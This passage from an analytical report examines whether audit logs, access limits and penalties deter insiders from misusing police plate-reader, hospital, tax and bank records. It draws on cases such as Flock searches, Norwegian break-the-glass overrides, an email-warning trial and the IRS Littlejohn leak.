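Flock's oldest safeguard is a box where the officer types a reason for the search. At first, it accepted almost any text. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, says that officers could enter "hehehe". In Norfolk, Virginia, three entries ("cj", "stolen" and "inv") accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years, according to the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). One officer repeatedly wrote "la la la la". In December 2025, Flock introduced a required drop-down menu of offense types, which Thomas (2025) announced in *Offense Type Dropdown* as a way to make searches easier to audit. The ACLU objects that the menu gives a dishonest officer a list of acceptable answers.

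In April 2026 Flock added Audit Assistance, which scans for patterns such as repeated searches for the same vehicle or searches by officers who are off the clock. An agency could choose whether to turn it on, and over a third did. In August the company went further. Its chief executive, Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, promised several changes by the end of the year or soon after:

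- Every police customer will have to use Audit Assistance.
- A user whose activity meets set criteria for abnormal behavior will lose access automatically until an administrator has reviewed it.
- Every search will need a case code. Officers can skip it in an emergency, but an administrator then gets a flag.
- The default storage period for plate data falls from 30 days to seven, although existing customers keep their current periods.

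The lockout combines audit and refusal, since a review of past searches leads the system to decline the next one. It might have stopped the Kentucky officer within days, because he allegedly searched for the same two vehicles repeatedly. It would do much less to stop an officer who looks someone up only once, as officers usually did with the Minnesota murder victim. An officer might also evade it by using someone else's login. *Five Indianapolis police officers accused of abusing Flock license plate readers* (Parks, 2026) reports that one officer allegedly used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times.

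Case codes make it harder for officers to lie about why they searched for a plate. An officer tracking an ex-partner's car can type "drug investigation" as the reason, but if the officer has to enter a case number, an auditor can open that file and check whether the car is in it. Fortune (2026) reported that the code has to come from the agency's own records system. An officer could still enter the number of a real but unrelated case, so Audit Assistance also looks for the same plate under several case numbers, according to Techlicious (2026).

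There is little evidence that these measures work. Langley writes that reviews prompted by Audit Assistance have been associated with several arrests, and calls the results of the optional case codes "promising" without giving a figure. Techlicious reports that the sheriff of Bibb County, Georgia, credited the tool with uncovering misuse by three deputies. The arrests and the Bibb County cases are examples of detection, and neither the company nor the sheriff has shown that fewer officers now attempt misuse.

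Some departments have restricted or ended access without waiting to find out whether logs would stop misuse. Milwaukee's police revoked most officers' access to Flock after the scandal there. FOX6's *Flock policy, Milwaukee police agree to changes; what we know* lists the only uses now allowed: serious crimes, critical missing persons, abductions and drug trafficking organizations. The police in Lufkin, Texas, switched off all their Flock cameras after a grand jury indicted an officer who had allegedly run more than 10,000 searches on his ex-girlfriend and people she knew.

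Once a court has issued an order of protection against an officer, the department can block that officer from searching for the person it protects. In Kentucky, blocking the officer from searching for the woman's two vehicles would have prevented the 241 searches while hardly interfering with police work, because a colleague could still look them up. Peggy Bell, who directed Delaware's criminal justice information system, told the Associated Press that no system could stop an officer from looking up his ex-wife's new boyfriend, because the boyfriend might one day come into contact with the police. That is a fair objection to a general rule, but a court order identifies the specific officer and person to keep apart.

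### What the caught cases leave out

Logs made most of these punishments possible. It is harder to tell whether they also deterred anybody, because officers who considered a search and decided against it don't appear in any log.

The number of cases a police department announces does not, alone, show how much misuse its logs prevent. Suppose two departments each have 100 officers who would look up an ex-partner if nobody kept records. In the first, the log deters 80 of them, and auditors catch half of the remaining 20. In the second, the log deters nobody, and auditors catch one in ten. Both departments announce ten cases. If the second department then buys a better auditing tool, which deters 50 officers and catches 20 of the other 50, its announced cases double while its misuse falls by half.

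This makes the increase in cases in 2026 hard to interpret. More than a third of the entries on the Institute for Justice's list are dated July to September, just after Audit Assistance arrived and while newspapers were searching public logs. Some of the increase must come from better detection, but misuse may also have grown along with the camera network. Flock says that misusers are a small share of its 140,000 active users, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The Washington Post's count of at least 50 accused officers, cited by TechSpot, is about 0.04% of that number. But if Flock users misused the system at the rate Minnesota documented in a single year, there would be about 1,100 misusers. The two systems differ, and Minnesota counted any improper lookup, so this comparison is rough at best.

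Minnesota comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. By April 2014, according to an update from the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor, the state had limited driver-record searches to a secure police network, begun random audits, and required officers to state a purpose when they looked at photographs. The state disclosed only a handful of disciplinary cases for 2013 to 2015, compared with 88 employees who had misused the data in fiscal year 2012. Deterrence could explain the difference, but investigators may also have looked less hard or passed more cases to local agencies. The figures also aren't directly comparable, since one counts disciplinary cases and the other counts employees who misused data.

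The scandal may also have discouraged officers from making searches they should have made. A lawyer who defended a Minnesota county in one of the lawsuits said the attention had "a chilling effect" on legitimate police use of the data. He had a client's interest to protect, but the worry is reasonable. An officer who expects to have to justify every search may skip a useful one, so audits can prevent legitimate use, as false refusals do.

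The false reasons in the logs are weak evidence that officers had the auditors in mind. An officer who was sure that nobody would read the log could type nonsense, as the one in Norfolk did. The officers in Kentucky and North Carolina allegedly chose plausible offenses, which suggests that they expected auditors to give the log a quick look at most. If so, the log affected the reasons they typed but had little effect on what they searched for.

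A better test is possible because Flock's customers adopted Audit Assistance at different times. The company could apply its current detection rules to searches made before and after the tool's arrival, both in departments that adopted it early and in those that waited. With the same rules applied throughout, a drop in flags among the early adopters would point to deterrence. However, departments that volunteer may differ from the rest, and officers may learn to avoid the patterns that trigger flags. A rule that takes effect for everyone on a known date, like the FBI's later requirement of approval for certain searches of intercepted communications, avoids the problem of volunteers differing from the rest but has no comparison group.

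Random checks would measure misuse more directly, because they don't depend on flags or complaints. Police in Miami-Dade already run quarterly audits in which they can ask officers picked at random to explain their searches. But if misuse is rare, the samples would have to be large. If one search in 10,000 is improper, a sample of 1,000 will contain no improper searches about 90% of the time. A department would have to check about 10,000 searches to expect to find one improper search, and more than that every year to tell whether the rate was falling.

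## What has stopped hospital staff from opening records they had no reason to see?

In a 2018 trial at an American medical center, a warning email sent the night staff improperly opened a patient's record stopped nearly all recipients from doing it again. The evidence for other measures is weaker, and nobody seems to have measured how many first improper accesses any of them prevents. Hospitals also can't refuse access as freely as police forces can, because withholding a record can harm a patient.

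### Why hospitals leave records open

A doctor who admits an unconscious patient at night may need to know about allergies and medicines within minutes, and nobody could have written a rule beforehand linking the two. Røstad (2009) argued in *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, a Norwegian doctoral thesis, that care is often unpredictable and hard to fit to strict rules, so clinicians need a way around the controls in an emergency. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a master's thesis on access to hospital records in Norway, repeats Røstad's comparison with other safety-critical systems, such as railway signals and nuclear plants, where the usual rule is to deny access when in doubt, whereas in health care it is to allow it.

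Access rules are hard to write even for ordinary days, so hospitals often leave access open, keep a log and hope to detect misuse afterwards (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011, *Explanation-Based Auditing*).

Many hospitals add a weak barrier called break-the-glass access, named after the pane that covers a fire alarm. The system refuses at first, but the clinician can override the refusal by giving a reason, and someone is supposed to review the override later. A mistaken refusal takes only a few seconds to override and doesn't hold up treatment.

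Portuguese law reserves genetic test results for specialists. At São João, a large hospital in Porto, the first list of users authorized to see them had eleven doctors on it. If anyone else clicks on a genetic report, a window warns them that they are not authorized and that opening it will have consequences. The user can turn back, or give a reason and read on. The system records either choice and emails a weekly summary to the user's superior, as Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues (2010) explain in *A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare*.

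### When overriding becomes routine

Somebody has to check the overrides, so the barrier is useful only if they are fairly rare. They were common in Norway, where hospitals had one override for emergencies and another for ordinary, lawful needs that the access rules had failed to anticipate. Hystad reports that when Røstad studied eight hospitals in central Norway, staff used the ordinary override 54,096 times in one month and the emergency one 67 times. The ordinary override accounted for 17% of all record openings.

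Those figures aren't quite consistent. If 54,096 is 17% of the total, there were about 318,000 openings, but Hystad also gives the 67 emergency uses as 0.07%, which implies about 96,000. The 54,096 probably counts patients' records that somebody opened this way at least once. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a later review, reports that about 12,300 staff in Norway, roughly 45% of all users, had authorized themselves to open about half of 100,000 patient records, which fits this reading.

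Other counts are similar. At Rikshospitalet in Oslo, staff used overrides for about 15% of the documents they opened. At Sørlandet, a hospital trust in southern Norway, staff used the ordinary override more than 16,000 times a month in the late summer of 2013. Sørlandet already had a newer type of access control, which automatically opens a patient's record to the staff involved once somebody decides to treat the patient. This control still did not match how patients moved through the hospital.

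Checking 16,000 overrides a month at two minutes each would take more than three people working full time. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) found it infeasible to audit the log for misuse because it was so large and the recorded reasons were so uninformative. At Rikshospitalet, a third of the most frequent overriders did not deliberately choose a reason from the list. Clinicians at Sørlandet complained that the list often lacked their real reason. A doctor whose reason is missing has to pick a false one, which makes the log entry look the same as a snooper's.

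The barrier in Porto turned some staff away. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues (2013), in *Log analysis of human computer interactions regarding Break The Glass accesses*, counted 5,608 attempts by staff outside the authorized group between May 2009 and December 2012. Staff overrode the barrier in 55% of these attempts and gave up in 45%, whereas every such attempt had succeeded before the barrier existed. The number of genetic reports that staff outside the group read still rose, from about 47 a month to about 70, while the hospital's stock of such reports grew to 2.7 times its earlier size.

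Some of those who gave up were probably curious and had second thoughts. Others may have had a good reason to look but been put off by the warning or mistaken it for a software fault. In 93% of abandoned attempts, the user closed the browser instead of clicking the button for turning back. Farinha and colleagues had expected that, over time, only people who needed a report would go on to open it. But users overrode the warning in 55% of attempts over the whole period, about the same as the 54% in the first fifteen weeks.

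The reasons Porto's staff gave would not help a reviewer much either. They chose "urgency" in 40% of the overrides. One user claimed to belong to the authorized group in all 131 of their overrides, and another wrote in 124 of 126 that they had requested the test themselves. The second claim may well be true, since in 525 overrides (17% of the total) users said they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. A rule that let doctors read the results of tests they ordered would have removed those overrides, leaving the reviewer with fewer to check and a larger share of suspicious ones.

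### Letting software read the log

The University of Michigan's hospitals produced over 4 million log records in one week, so Fabbri and LeFevre proposed that software first set aside every access it can explain, such as a doctor opening the record of a patient who had an appointment with them. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026), a review of such methods, reports that these explanations could account for over 94% of accesses. If the same share held for a week at Michigan, up to 240,000 records would remain, far too many for people to read.

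A pilot at Oslo University Hospital went further by scoring each lookup on how unusual it was. Out of about 7.3 million lookups, the software gave 150 a particularly high score. The hospital passed 29 of those to clinic managers, or about one in every 250,000 lookups.

The pilot almost certainly missed many unjustified lookups. In two Norwegian surveys that Hystad cites, between 13.6% and 17.6% of staff admitted to having read confidential records without a professional reason. That would be at least 136 people among 1,000 users, and the 7.3 million lookups probably came from many more than 1,000. The surveys did not ask about the same period, and the pilot tested only eight of the seventeen suspicious patterns its designers had listed, but neither point seems likely to explain the whole gap.

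The same surveys show that auditing can deter legitimate work. In one, 5.1% of respondents said they had at least once avoided reading something they should have read because the lookup was traceable. In the other, 14.7% agreed at least partly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading something they needed. These respondents had no obvious reason to exaggerate, unlike the Minnesota lawyer who complained of a chilling effect on the police and had a client to defend.

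### A warning on the same night

Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, tested email warnings, which cost almost nothing. From January through July 2018, the monitoring system at a large academic medical center flagged 444 members of its medical staff for opening, without permission, the records of patients they were not treating. The hospital emailed 219 of them the night they were flagged, telling them that it knew they had opened a patient's record, that it could see no work-related reason for this, and that such lookups violate patients' privacy. The other 225 received no email.

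| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Opened a record improperly again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat accesses in total | 4 | 326 |
| Repeat accesses to the same patient's record | 4 | 313 |
| Average improper accesses per person, including the first | 1.02 | 2.45 |

The drop from 40% to 2% is a 95% reduction, much larger than the effect of audits on village roads in Indonesia, where missing spending fell by about 30%. One likely reason is that the email left employees in no doubt that somebody had noticed, on the same day they looked at the record. This fits the evidence that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

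Nearly all the repeat accesses were to the same patient's record. This looks more like interest in one person, perhaps a sick relative or a colleague, than like general browsing. The hospital bans looking up family, friends and coworkers without written authorization, and some staff may not have known that or may have thought it a formality. For them, the email may have worked more by teaching them about the rule than by threatening them. The Kentucky police officer who allegedly searched for the same two vehicles 2,048 times had a similar fixation, but he typed in false reasons and presumably knew the rule.

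The study has several weaknesses. It is labeled nonrandomized, yet it reports that the hospital randomly selected the people to be warned. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap this wide if the selection was random, but otherwise the warned employees may have differed from the others in ways the paper does not describe. Culbertson worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records and so stands to gain from a favorable result. The description of the statistics also refers to a comparison of hospitals' unreimbursed Medicaid costs, evidently from another study. That sentence doesn't affect the main result, since the averages in the table follow directly from the counts.

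The hospital also disciplined nobody until the trial was over, when it disciplined all the offenders. The trial therefore measured the effect of an email warning before staff could see whether discipline would follow. If staff learned over several years that nothing followed the email, they might start to ignore it. The trial could follow people for seven months at most, and those flagged in late July had only days to reoffend.

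The trial's most important limit is that everyone in it had already opened a record improperly. At the rates in the table, 444 unwarned employees would have made about 1,090 improper accesses, including their first, and 444 warned employees about 450. The email would have prevented most of the total but none of the 444 first accesses. Staff who hear about a colleague's email might be deterred from a first improper access, but the trial did not test for that.

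The method also needs accurate flags. The hospital later confirmed that every access it had flagged was a violation. At Sørlandet, staff stepped outside the access rules 16,000 times a month, mostly for good reasons, so sending the same email there would have meant accusing thousands of honest clinicians. A hospital would need to fix its access rules, or use software that can explain most lookups, before sending such warnings automatically.

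### What staff say they would do

A survey in Taiwan seems to support deterrence more broadly. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* (Kuo, Talley and Cheng, 2019) analyzed 303 questionnaires from staff at a medical center with nearly 1,200 beds. Respondents rated statements about electronic medical records (EMR), such as "If I don't follow EMR privacy policies, I will be penalized", on a seven-point scale. Those who saw punishment as more certain or more severe were more likely to say they intended to follow the privacy policy. How strongly the perceived certainty of punishment was linked to this intention depended on how closely respondents thought the hospital monitored them.

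The survey did not measure what anyone did. One question asked whether people intended to "continue complying", and a snooper would have had little reason to disagree on a form handed out by a departmental coordinator, even an anonymous one. The survey covered only units willing to take part, and their staff may be more conscientious than the rest. The link could also run the other way, because people who already follow the rules may more readily believe that the hospital punishes those who don't. The trial's 444 employees had presumably all accepted their hospital's privacy policy too, yet 40% of those who got no warning broke it again.

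### Would narrower access have prevented it?

In a well-known American case, 23 security guards in the emergency department of Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital, in Washington State, used their own logins to open the records of 419 patients. HealthLeaders' *WA Hospital Fined $240K After Nosy ER Guards Probe Patient Records* dates the lookups to 2016 and 2017. More than five years after the last lookup, the US health department announced that the hospital, not the guards, would pay $240,000 to settle the matter (HHS, 2023).

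Narrower access would almost certainly have stopped the 23 security guards at Yakima from snooping in patients' records. Thomson Reuters' *HHS Investigation of Snooping Security Guards Results in $240,000 Settlement* notes that the guards did not need the records to do their jobs. A guard may need to know which room a patient is in, but these guards could see treatment notes and insurance details. Too many people were involved to blame one bad employee, and removing the records from the guards' accounts would not have harmed patients.

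In April 2026, Ontario's privacy commissioner fined a clerk at a children's hospital $2,000, less than $5 a patient, for opening the records of 436 patients over about seven months in 2024. According to Hart and Toma (2026), in *Ontario IPC Levies Second AMP Under PHIPA for Snooping in Health Records*, the case came to light when a nurse appeared to know details of her stepchild's care, although she was not the child's legal guardian. The hospital checked who had opened the child's record and found that the clerk, who worked with the nurse, had done so. It then audited everything else the clerk had done.

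A patient services clerk has to be able to find patients, so the hospital could not have closed the system to her. It could perhaps have hidden the clinical notes and reports that she also read, which would have made the snooping less harmful and probably less interesting to her. The commissioner did not fault the hospital for leaving them open and found its safeguards reasonable in the circumstances, as Bettio (2026) reports in *Another Administrative Monetary Penalty Under Ontario's PHIPA Issued*.

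The commissioner's first such fine went to a doctor with a commercial motive. In three weeks he ran 146 searches for newborn boys in a record system shared by several hospitals, and he or his clinic phoned or texted at least 91 families to offer circumcisions, according to BLG's *PHIPA Decision 298* (2025). Two parents complained. A doctor doesn't need to search by sex for babies who aren't his patients. A system that only let him open the records of patients referred to him would have stopped this with little harm to anyone's care.

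Snooping can last for years when a job requires wide access to records. *More than decade long snooping of patient records finally brought to light*, by the law firm Nixon Peabody (2021), describes an employee of Aultman, an Ohio hospital group, who may have improperly opened the records of more than 7,000 patients between September 2009 and April 2021, or about a dozen a week. The employee coordinated patients' care, a job that might involve almost any patient in the hospital. A strict block might well have delayed treatment, but a weekly comparison of the records the employee opened with the patients they were coordinating could have exposed the pattern within months. Aultman dismissed the employee.

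### Letting patients see who looked

A routine check of the log doesn't seem to have uncovered either Ontario case. Parents complained about the doctor, and the hospital looked into the clerk only after a nurse's questions about her stepchild made its privacy office suspicious. Some countries let patients see the log, which gives them a chance to notice snooping themselves. Norwegian patients have a legal right to know who has opened their records, according to *Patient Use and Experience With Online Access to Electronic Health Records*. Estonians can use a national patient portal to see which health workers have viewed their data.

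Patients have a personal stake in the log, and they often know things that the hospital does not. An ex-husband's name in the log would mean nothing to a privacy officer but would alarm the patient. The rule that staff broke in the email trial was partly aimed at lookups of family, friends and coworkers, so patients would probably recognize many of the names. They would be much less help against the Ontario clerk, because most of the 436 patients whose records she opened presumably had no idea who she was.

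The log can also be hard for patients to interpret, because someone who has spent a week in hospital may find dozens of unfamiliar names in it. Nearly all will be people who had good reason to open the record, such as laboratory staff the patient never met. Fabbri and LeFevre's explanations could help with this too. If the log showed "prepared your blood test" next to a name, the patient would only need to ask about the entries with no explanation.

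No study seems to have tested whether staff snoop less when patients can see the log. *The NORDeHEALTH 2022 Patient Survey* (Hägglund, Kharko and colleagues, 2023) covered users of the national portals in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Estonia, but patient surveys cannot settle the question because patients can't report lookups they never noticed. Norway has a better starting point. Researchers there had already asked staff anonymously whether they had read records without a reason, and 13.6% to 17.6% admitted that they had. Repeating those questions now would show whether that share has fallen. To link any fall to the visible log, researchers would need to compare hospitals that showed patients their logs online at different times.

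## What do tax, bank and payment records show about monitoring insiders?

Staff at the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), face heavier penalties for snooping than staff at the police forces and hospitals described so far. Opening a tax return without a work reason is a federal crime, and managers are generally expected to propose dismissing anyone who does it. Investigators still took about three years to reach the contractor behind the worst leak in the agency's history.

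The *Taxpayer Browsing Protection Act* (1997) made it a crime to look at tax records without authorization. A willful violation carries up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine, and anyone convicted loses their job. Passing the information on is a felony with a maximum sentence of five years. Taxpayers can sue over either offense. IRS staff with a valid login can still be convicted because the law punishes the looking itself, so the Supreme Court's later narrowing of the hacking law in the Georgia police sergeant's case does not protect them.

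### What happens to IRS staff who browse

The IRS calls such lookups UNAX, short for unauthorized access. Its manual bars employees from opening the records of spouses, ex-spouses, relatives and close friends, and from opening those of celebrities unless the work requires it. The agency's modern systems send their logs to a central store. There, the IRS's cybersecurity office and a team at the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), an independent watchdog, search for suspicious lookups. Employees must also report any they learn about.

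*IRS Security of Taxpayer Information* (2022), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, counts the results of the employee cases that the IRS closed in fiscal years 2012 to 2021.

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All closed cases | 1,694 | 100% |
| No proof of a violation | 852 | 50% |
| Employee left before a decision | 380 | 22% |
| Violation proven | 462 | 27% |
| *Of the proven cases:* | | |
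| Suspended | 243 | 53% |
| Removed | 105 | 23% |
| Resigned | 35 | 8% |
| Other, such as a reprimand | 79 | 17% |

The IRS removed 23% of proven offenders, about ten times the share of Minnesota police employees fired by their agencies. In the earlier example of a $200 look at a neighbor's file, the IRS's 27% chance of proof and 23% chance of removal would cut the expected penalty from $150 to about $75. But 380 other employees left during their cases, and some must have left because of them. If all 380 did, and resignations are also counted, the expected penalty rises to about $370, which would deter someone who calculated it correctly.

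The penalty also comes late. An average case took 464 days, of which TIGTA's investigation took 254 and the IRS's decision 211. The IRS had shut down its specialist unit for these cases around 2014, and from 2017 its part of a case averaged 332 days, against a goal of 180. The hospital that emailed its staff on the night of an improper lookup responded much faster, though much more mildly.

Prosecution is rare. The Justice Department accepted 35 of the 2,043 cases that TIGTA referred to it over the ten years, and 24 ended in a guilty outcome. TIGTA's *Access to and Safeguarding Federal Tax Information, Investigating Unauthorized Access* (2024) covers 1,028 later cases, from October 2017 to July 2023. Prosecutors had declined 642 of them and had accepted or were still considering six. Investigators never referred the other 380, in some cases because they had disproved the allegation or found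 that the access was accidental. Prosecutors commonly consider how many records the employee opened, why, and whether the information went any further, so an employee who looks at one record out of curiosity is unlikely to be prosecuted.

The IRS proved about 46 violations a year. About 86,000 of its employees could open at least one sensitive system in July 2023, so the yearly rate was roughly 0.05%, compared with 0.8% of police users in Minnesota. The difference is weak evidence that tough penalties work, because the IRS counts only willful lookups that it can prove, and neither figure includes misuse that nobody noticed. An anonymous survey like the one Norwegian researchers gave hospital staff would be a better test.

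Access explains some of the pattern. The division that handles most individual taxpayers' accounts employed 42% of the workforce but produced about 58% of the cases, probably because more of its staff work with tax records. According to *Confidentiality of Tax Data* (1999), an earlier GAO report, the IRS believed that the best long-term remedy was to modernize its computers so that it could restrict which taxpayers' records each employee could open.

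### The contractor the monitoring missed

Charles Littlejohn had worked on IRS contracts before, and in 2017 he returned to the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton hoping to get President Donald Trump's tax returns. He told the court that voters should be able to see them. Early in 2018 the firm assigned him to a project that gave him the access he needed.

The IRS contractor knew roughly what the monitoring looked for. According to the Justice Department's *Former IRS Contractor Sentenced for Disclosing Tax Return Information to News Organizations*, he searched with broad parameters that hid which taxpayer he wanted. Because the IRS had controls to detect large transfers from its devices, he then uploaded the returns to a private website. He saved copies on several personal devices, including an iPod. He also destroyed the virtual machines (simulated computers) he had used, in one case minutes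 after stealing a set of data.

In 2020 he did it again on a larger scale. He wrote a query for the 500 taxpayers with the highest incomes in each of the past 15 years, and took the records of about 7,600 people and 600 companies and other entities. He gave the earlier records to The New York Times and the 2020 records to ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom.

| Date | Event | Months since the first theft |
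|---|---|---|
| End of November 2018 | Has 15 years of the president's records | 0 |
| August 2019 | Gives them to The New York Times | 9 |
| July and August 2020 | Steals the wealthy taxpayers' records | 20 |
| September 2020 | The New York Times publishes | 22 |
| June 2021 | ProPublica publishes | 30 |
| November 1, 2021 | Investigators first visit him | 35 |
| January 2024 | Sentenced to five years | 62 |

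Most of these dates come from *Defendant Charles Littlejohn's Memorandum in Aid of Sentencing* (2024), which his lawyers wrote. The inspector general's office puts the start of the thefts in August 2019, but a defendant has little reason to overstate how long his crime lasted. The date of the visit comes from The Washington Times (2024), which also reports that after the first articles Littlejohn took comfort in a public statement by the IRS commissioner that seemed to suggest the leak had come from somewhere else.

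The log failed here for a different reason than in the Kentucky police case, where anyone who looked would have seen the pattern. Littlejohn's project involved running large queries on tax data, so a reviewer would have had to notice that some of them were too large or covered the wrong people. Anti-browsing programs mostly look for employees who open the files of people they know.

His employer, Booz Allen Hamilton (2025), told the appeals court that it could not detect what he did on IRS systems, which only the IRS monitored. The company had an interest in saying so because taxpayers were suing it. It is still common for the client to hold the log while the contractor has the power to dismiss the user. In January 2026 the Treasury canceled all 31 of its contracts with the firm, worth $21 million, and blamed it for inadequate safeguards.

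A greater chance of being caught may not have deterred him. His lawyers' memorandum quotes a note from 2020 in which he wrote that giving the data to the press "would almost certainly mean signing my life away to misery". The quotation suits the defense's portrayal of him as a man acting on principle, but it is also consistent with his conduct, since he expected a severe penalty and leaked the records anyway. The monitoring seems to have changed his methods but had little effect on his decision. Becker's formula can account for such a person only if Y, the gain from the offense, is very large.

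The district judge sentenced Littlejohn to five years in prison, the maximum for the one count he had admitted, although the sentencing guidelines suggested a year to a year and a half. The appeals court upheld the sentence in *United States of America v. Charles Edward Littlejohn* on July 17, 2026, and accepted that only the maximum would sufficiently deter other officials and contractors. His lawyers found only nine earlier cases under the same law, and most had ended in probation. One defendant who received probation had sold the tax returns and other confidential information of at least 24 people for about $1,500. In May 2024, members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill to double the maximum prison term to ten years and raise the fine from $5,000 to $250,000. The evidence on deterrence suggests that this would achieve less than finding offenders sooner than the three years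 it took to find Littlejohn.

The sentence did not limit the damage either. By November 2024 the IRS had concluded that the breach affected about 406,000 taxpayers, according to TIGTA's *Thousands of Notifications to Taxpayers Affected by the Large-Scale Data Breach* (2025). About 12,200 of the notification letters came back undelivered. ProPublica has used the data of at least 152 people and still holds the rest, so the others don't know whether it will use theirs.

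### What the IRS changed

TIGTA's investigators had asked the agency for better logging, limits on moving data inside the IRS and a block on external storage. In June 2024 the IRS replied that it had:

- brought its audit logs together in one place, with better tools for spotting unusual activity;
- disabled external storage devices, unless an executive approves an exception;
- restricted emailing taxpayer information outside the agency;
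- begun labeling documents by sensitivity;
- arranged for contractors who skip their security training to lose network access automatically.

These are the agency's own statements, and TIGTA made no finding on whether they were true. Several of the measures are restrictions rather than audits, which is a sensible response to a man who knew how to make his activity look normal in the logs. But a ban on thumb drives would not have stopped him from using a private website, and the IRS did not mention uploads to outside sites in its list.

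The larger gap is in who has access to which systems. In July 2023, 91,661 users had access to at least one of 276 sensitive systems. They included 279 people whom the IRS's access records listed as having left, and 19 contractors whose latest background check was not favorable, although 11 of those later passed.

A narrower restriction might have stopped Littlejohn with little inconvenience to his colleagues. According to Booz Allen's brief, the IRS gave him access to *unmasked* data, meaning records that showed whose they were. Many analyses of tax data don't need names, so the IRS could have replaced them with codes or required a second person to approve any query that returned the full records of identifiable people. He could still have stolen a famous taxpayer's records if the amounts revealed whose they were, but it would have taken more work and left more unusual queries in the log.

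### The bank clerk who looked up the prime minister

Banks have a practical reason to let staff at every branch see customer records, since a customer may walk into any branch and expect service. An employee at a Puglia branch of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest bank, used this access to make more than 6,000 lookups on about 3,500 customers between February 2022 and April 2024, an average of roughly eleven per working day. The customers included Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni, her sister, her former partner and several ministers.

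The bank said that its own controls had picked up the lookups. It dismissed him in August 2024, and the public learned of the case from the press in October. If the controls did catch him, they were slow. The bank could have set a simple alarm on the accounts of the country's best-known politicians, because almost nobody in a provincial branch has a reason to open them. That alarm wouldn't have protected the thousands of customers who weren't famous, but the bank could have compared each lookup of their accounts with its other records to see whether the customer had visited, called or applied for anything that day. Fabbri and LeFevre proposed much the same check for hospitals.

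Intesa had judged that the breach did not pose a high risk to its customers, which under European privacy law meant that it didn't have to notify each of them. Italy's data protection authority disagreed in its first decision on the case, in November 2024. It gave the bank 20 days to inform everyone affected and left open whether the bank's security had been adequate. It also found that the bank's early reports had not made the extent of the breach clear. Notifying customers matters for deterrence as well as privacy, since customers who don't know that somebody looked at their data can't complain or sue.

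### Checking every search of payment data

One financial database has a reviewer for every search. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the US Treasury began to demand records from SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks around the world. The Treasury uses them to trace terrorist financing in its Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. Newspapers revealed the program in 2006, and an agreement between the United States and the European Union has governed the data from Europe since August 2010.

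Under the agreement, an analyst may search the data only if existing information gives a reason to believe the subject is connected to terrorism or its financing, and the analyst has to write that reason down. The Treasury keeps the data apart from its other systems and may not mine it for patterns. Independent overseers, including one appointed by the European Commission, can read every search as it happens or afterwards. They can ask for a better justification or block the search.

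The two sides review the program together every few years, and their reports give the number of searches.

| Review period | Searches | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| February 2011 to September 2012 | 31,797 | 1,590 |
| October 2012 to February 2014 | 22,838 | 1,343 |
| March 2014 to December 2015 | 27,095 | 1,232 |

The overseers blocked only a small fraction of 1% of the searches. Blocks may have been rare because analysts knew that somebody would read their justifications, so they wrote good ones and dropped searches they couldn't justify. But blocks would also be rare if the overseers routinely accepted whatever the analysts wrote. The reviewers could check which it was by slipping in a few test searches with weak justifications and counting how many got through.

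There is some evidence of rubber-stamping at an earlier step. Before SWIFT hands over any data, Europol, the EU's police agency, has to confirm that the Treasury's request is specific enough. Europol's data protection supervisors first inspected this work a few months after the agreement took effect, and found that Europol had approved every request even though the written requests were too general to judge.

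A few overseers can properly review every search here because the figures in the table come to only 60 to 75 searches per working day. The Treasury's analysts can also wait for an answer more easily than a doctor with an unconscious patient, and their reasons for searching are already on paper. A system with few users, few requests and reasons that someone can check does not need to rely on deterrence alone.

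### How much a mountain of reports yields

Banks also review transactions on a very large scale. US law requires them to send the government a suspicious activity report when they suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves money laundering or another crime. They must report suspected crimes by their own insiders whatever the amount. Financial firms of all kinds filed about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal 2023.

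The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them and published the results in 2018. In 2017 the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4% of the reports.

If that share held for all 19 banks, about 25,600 reports drew a response, or one for every 625 alerts. The banks spent around $2.4 billion a year on monitoring and related compliance work, or about $94,000 per report that drew a response. That figure overstates the cost of monitoring because the money also paid for checking new customers and screening for sanctioned people.

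The survey also understates the benefit. The banks had an interest in reporting a low figure because they want lighter duties, and they can count only the times when an investigator contacts them. Investigators who already have a suspect also search old reports for the name, usually without telling the bank that filed them, so a report that nobody read in 2017 may help convict someone in 2022. Any log is a poor way to find suspects, but once a complaint or tip identifies one, investigators can use it to see everything else that person did, as they did with the clerk at the children's hospital in Ontario.

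Banks have an incentive to file too many reports. A bank that misses a launderer risks a large fine, while a useless report takes only some staff time, and the law protects the bank from being sued by the customer it names. The Oslo hospital pilot forwarded too few lookups, and almost certainly missed most of the snooping as a result. An operator that has to report suspicious users, as some people have proposed for AI companies, will report too many or too few depending on which error the regulator punishes.

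### Moving to a channel that nobody records

American securities firms must keep their staff's business messages for years so that supervisors and regulators can read them. Firms therefore record email and office chat, but many employees did business on WhatsApp, Signal and text messages, which the firms did not keep.

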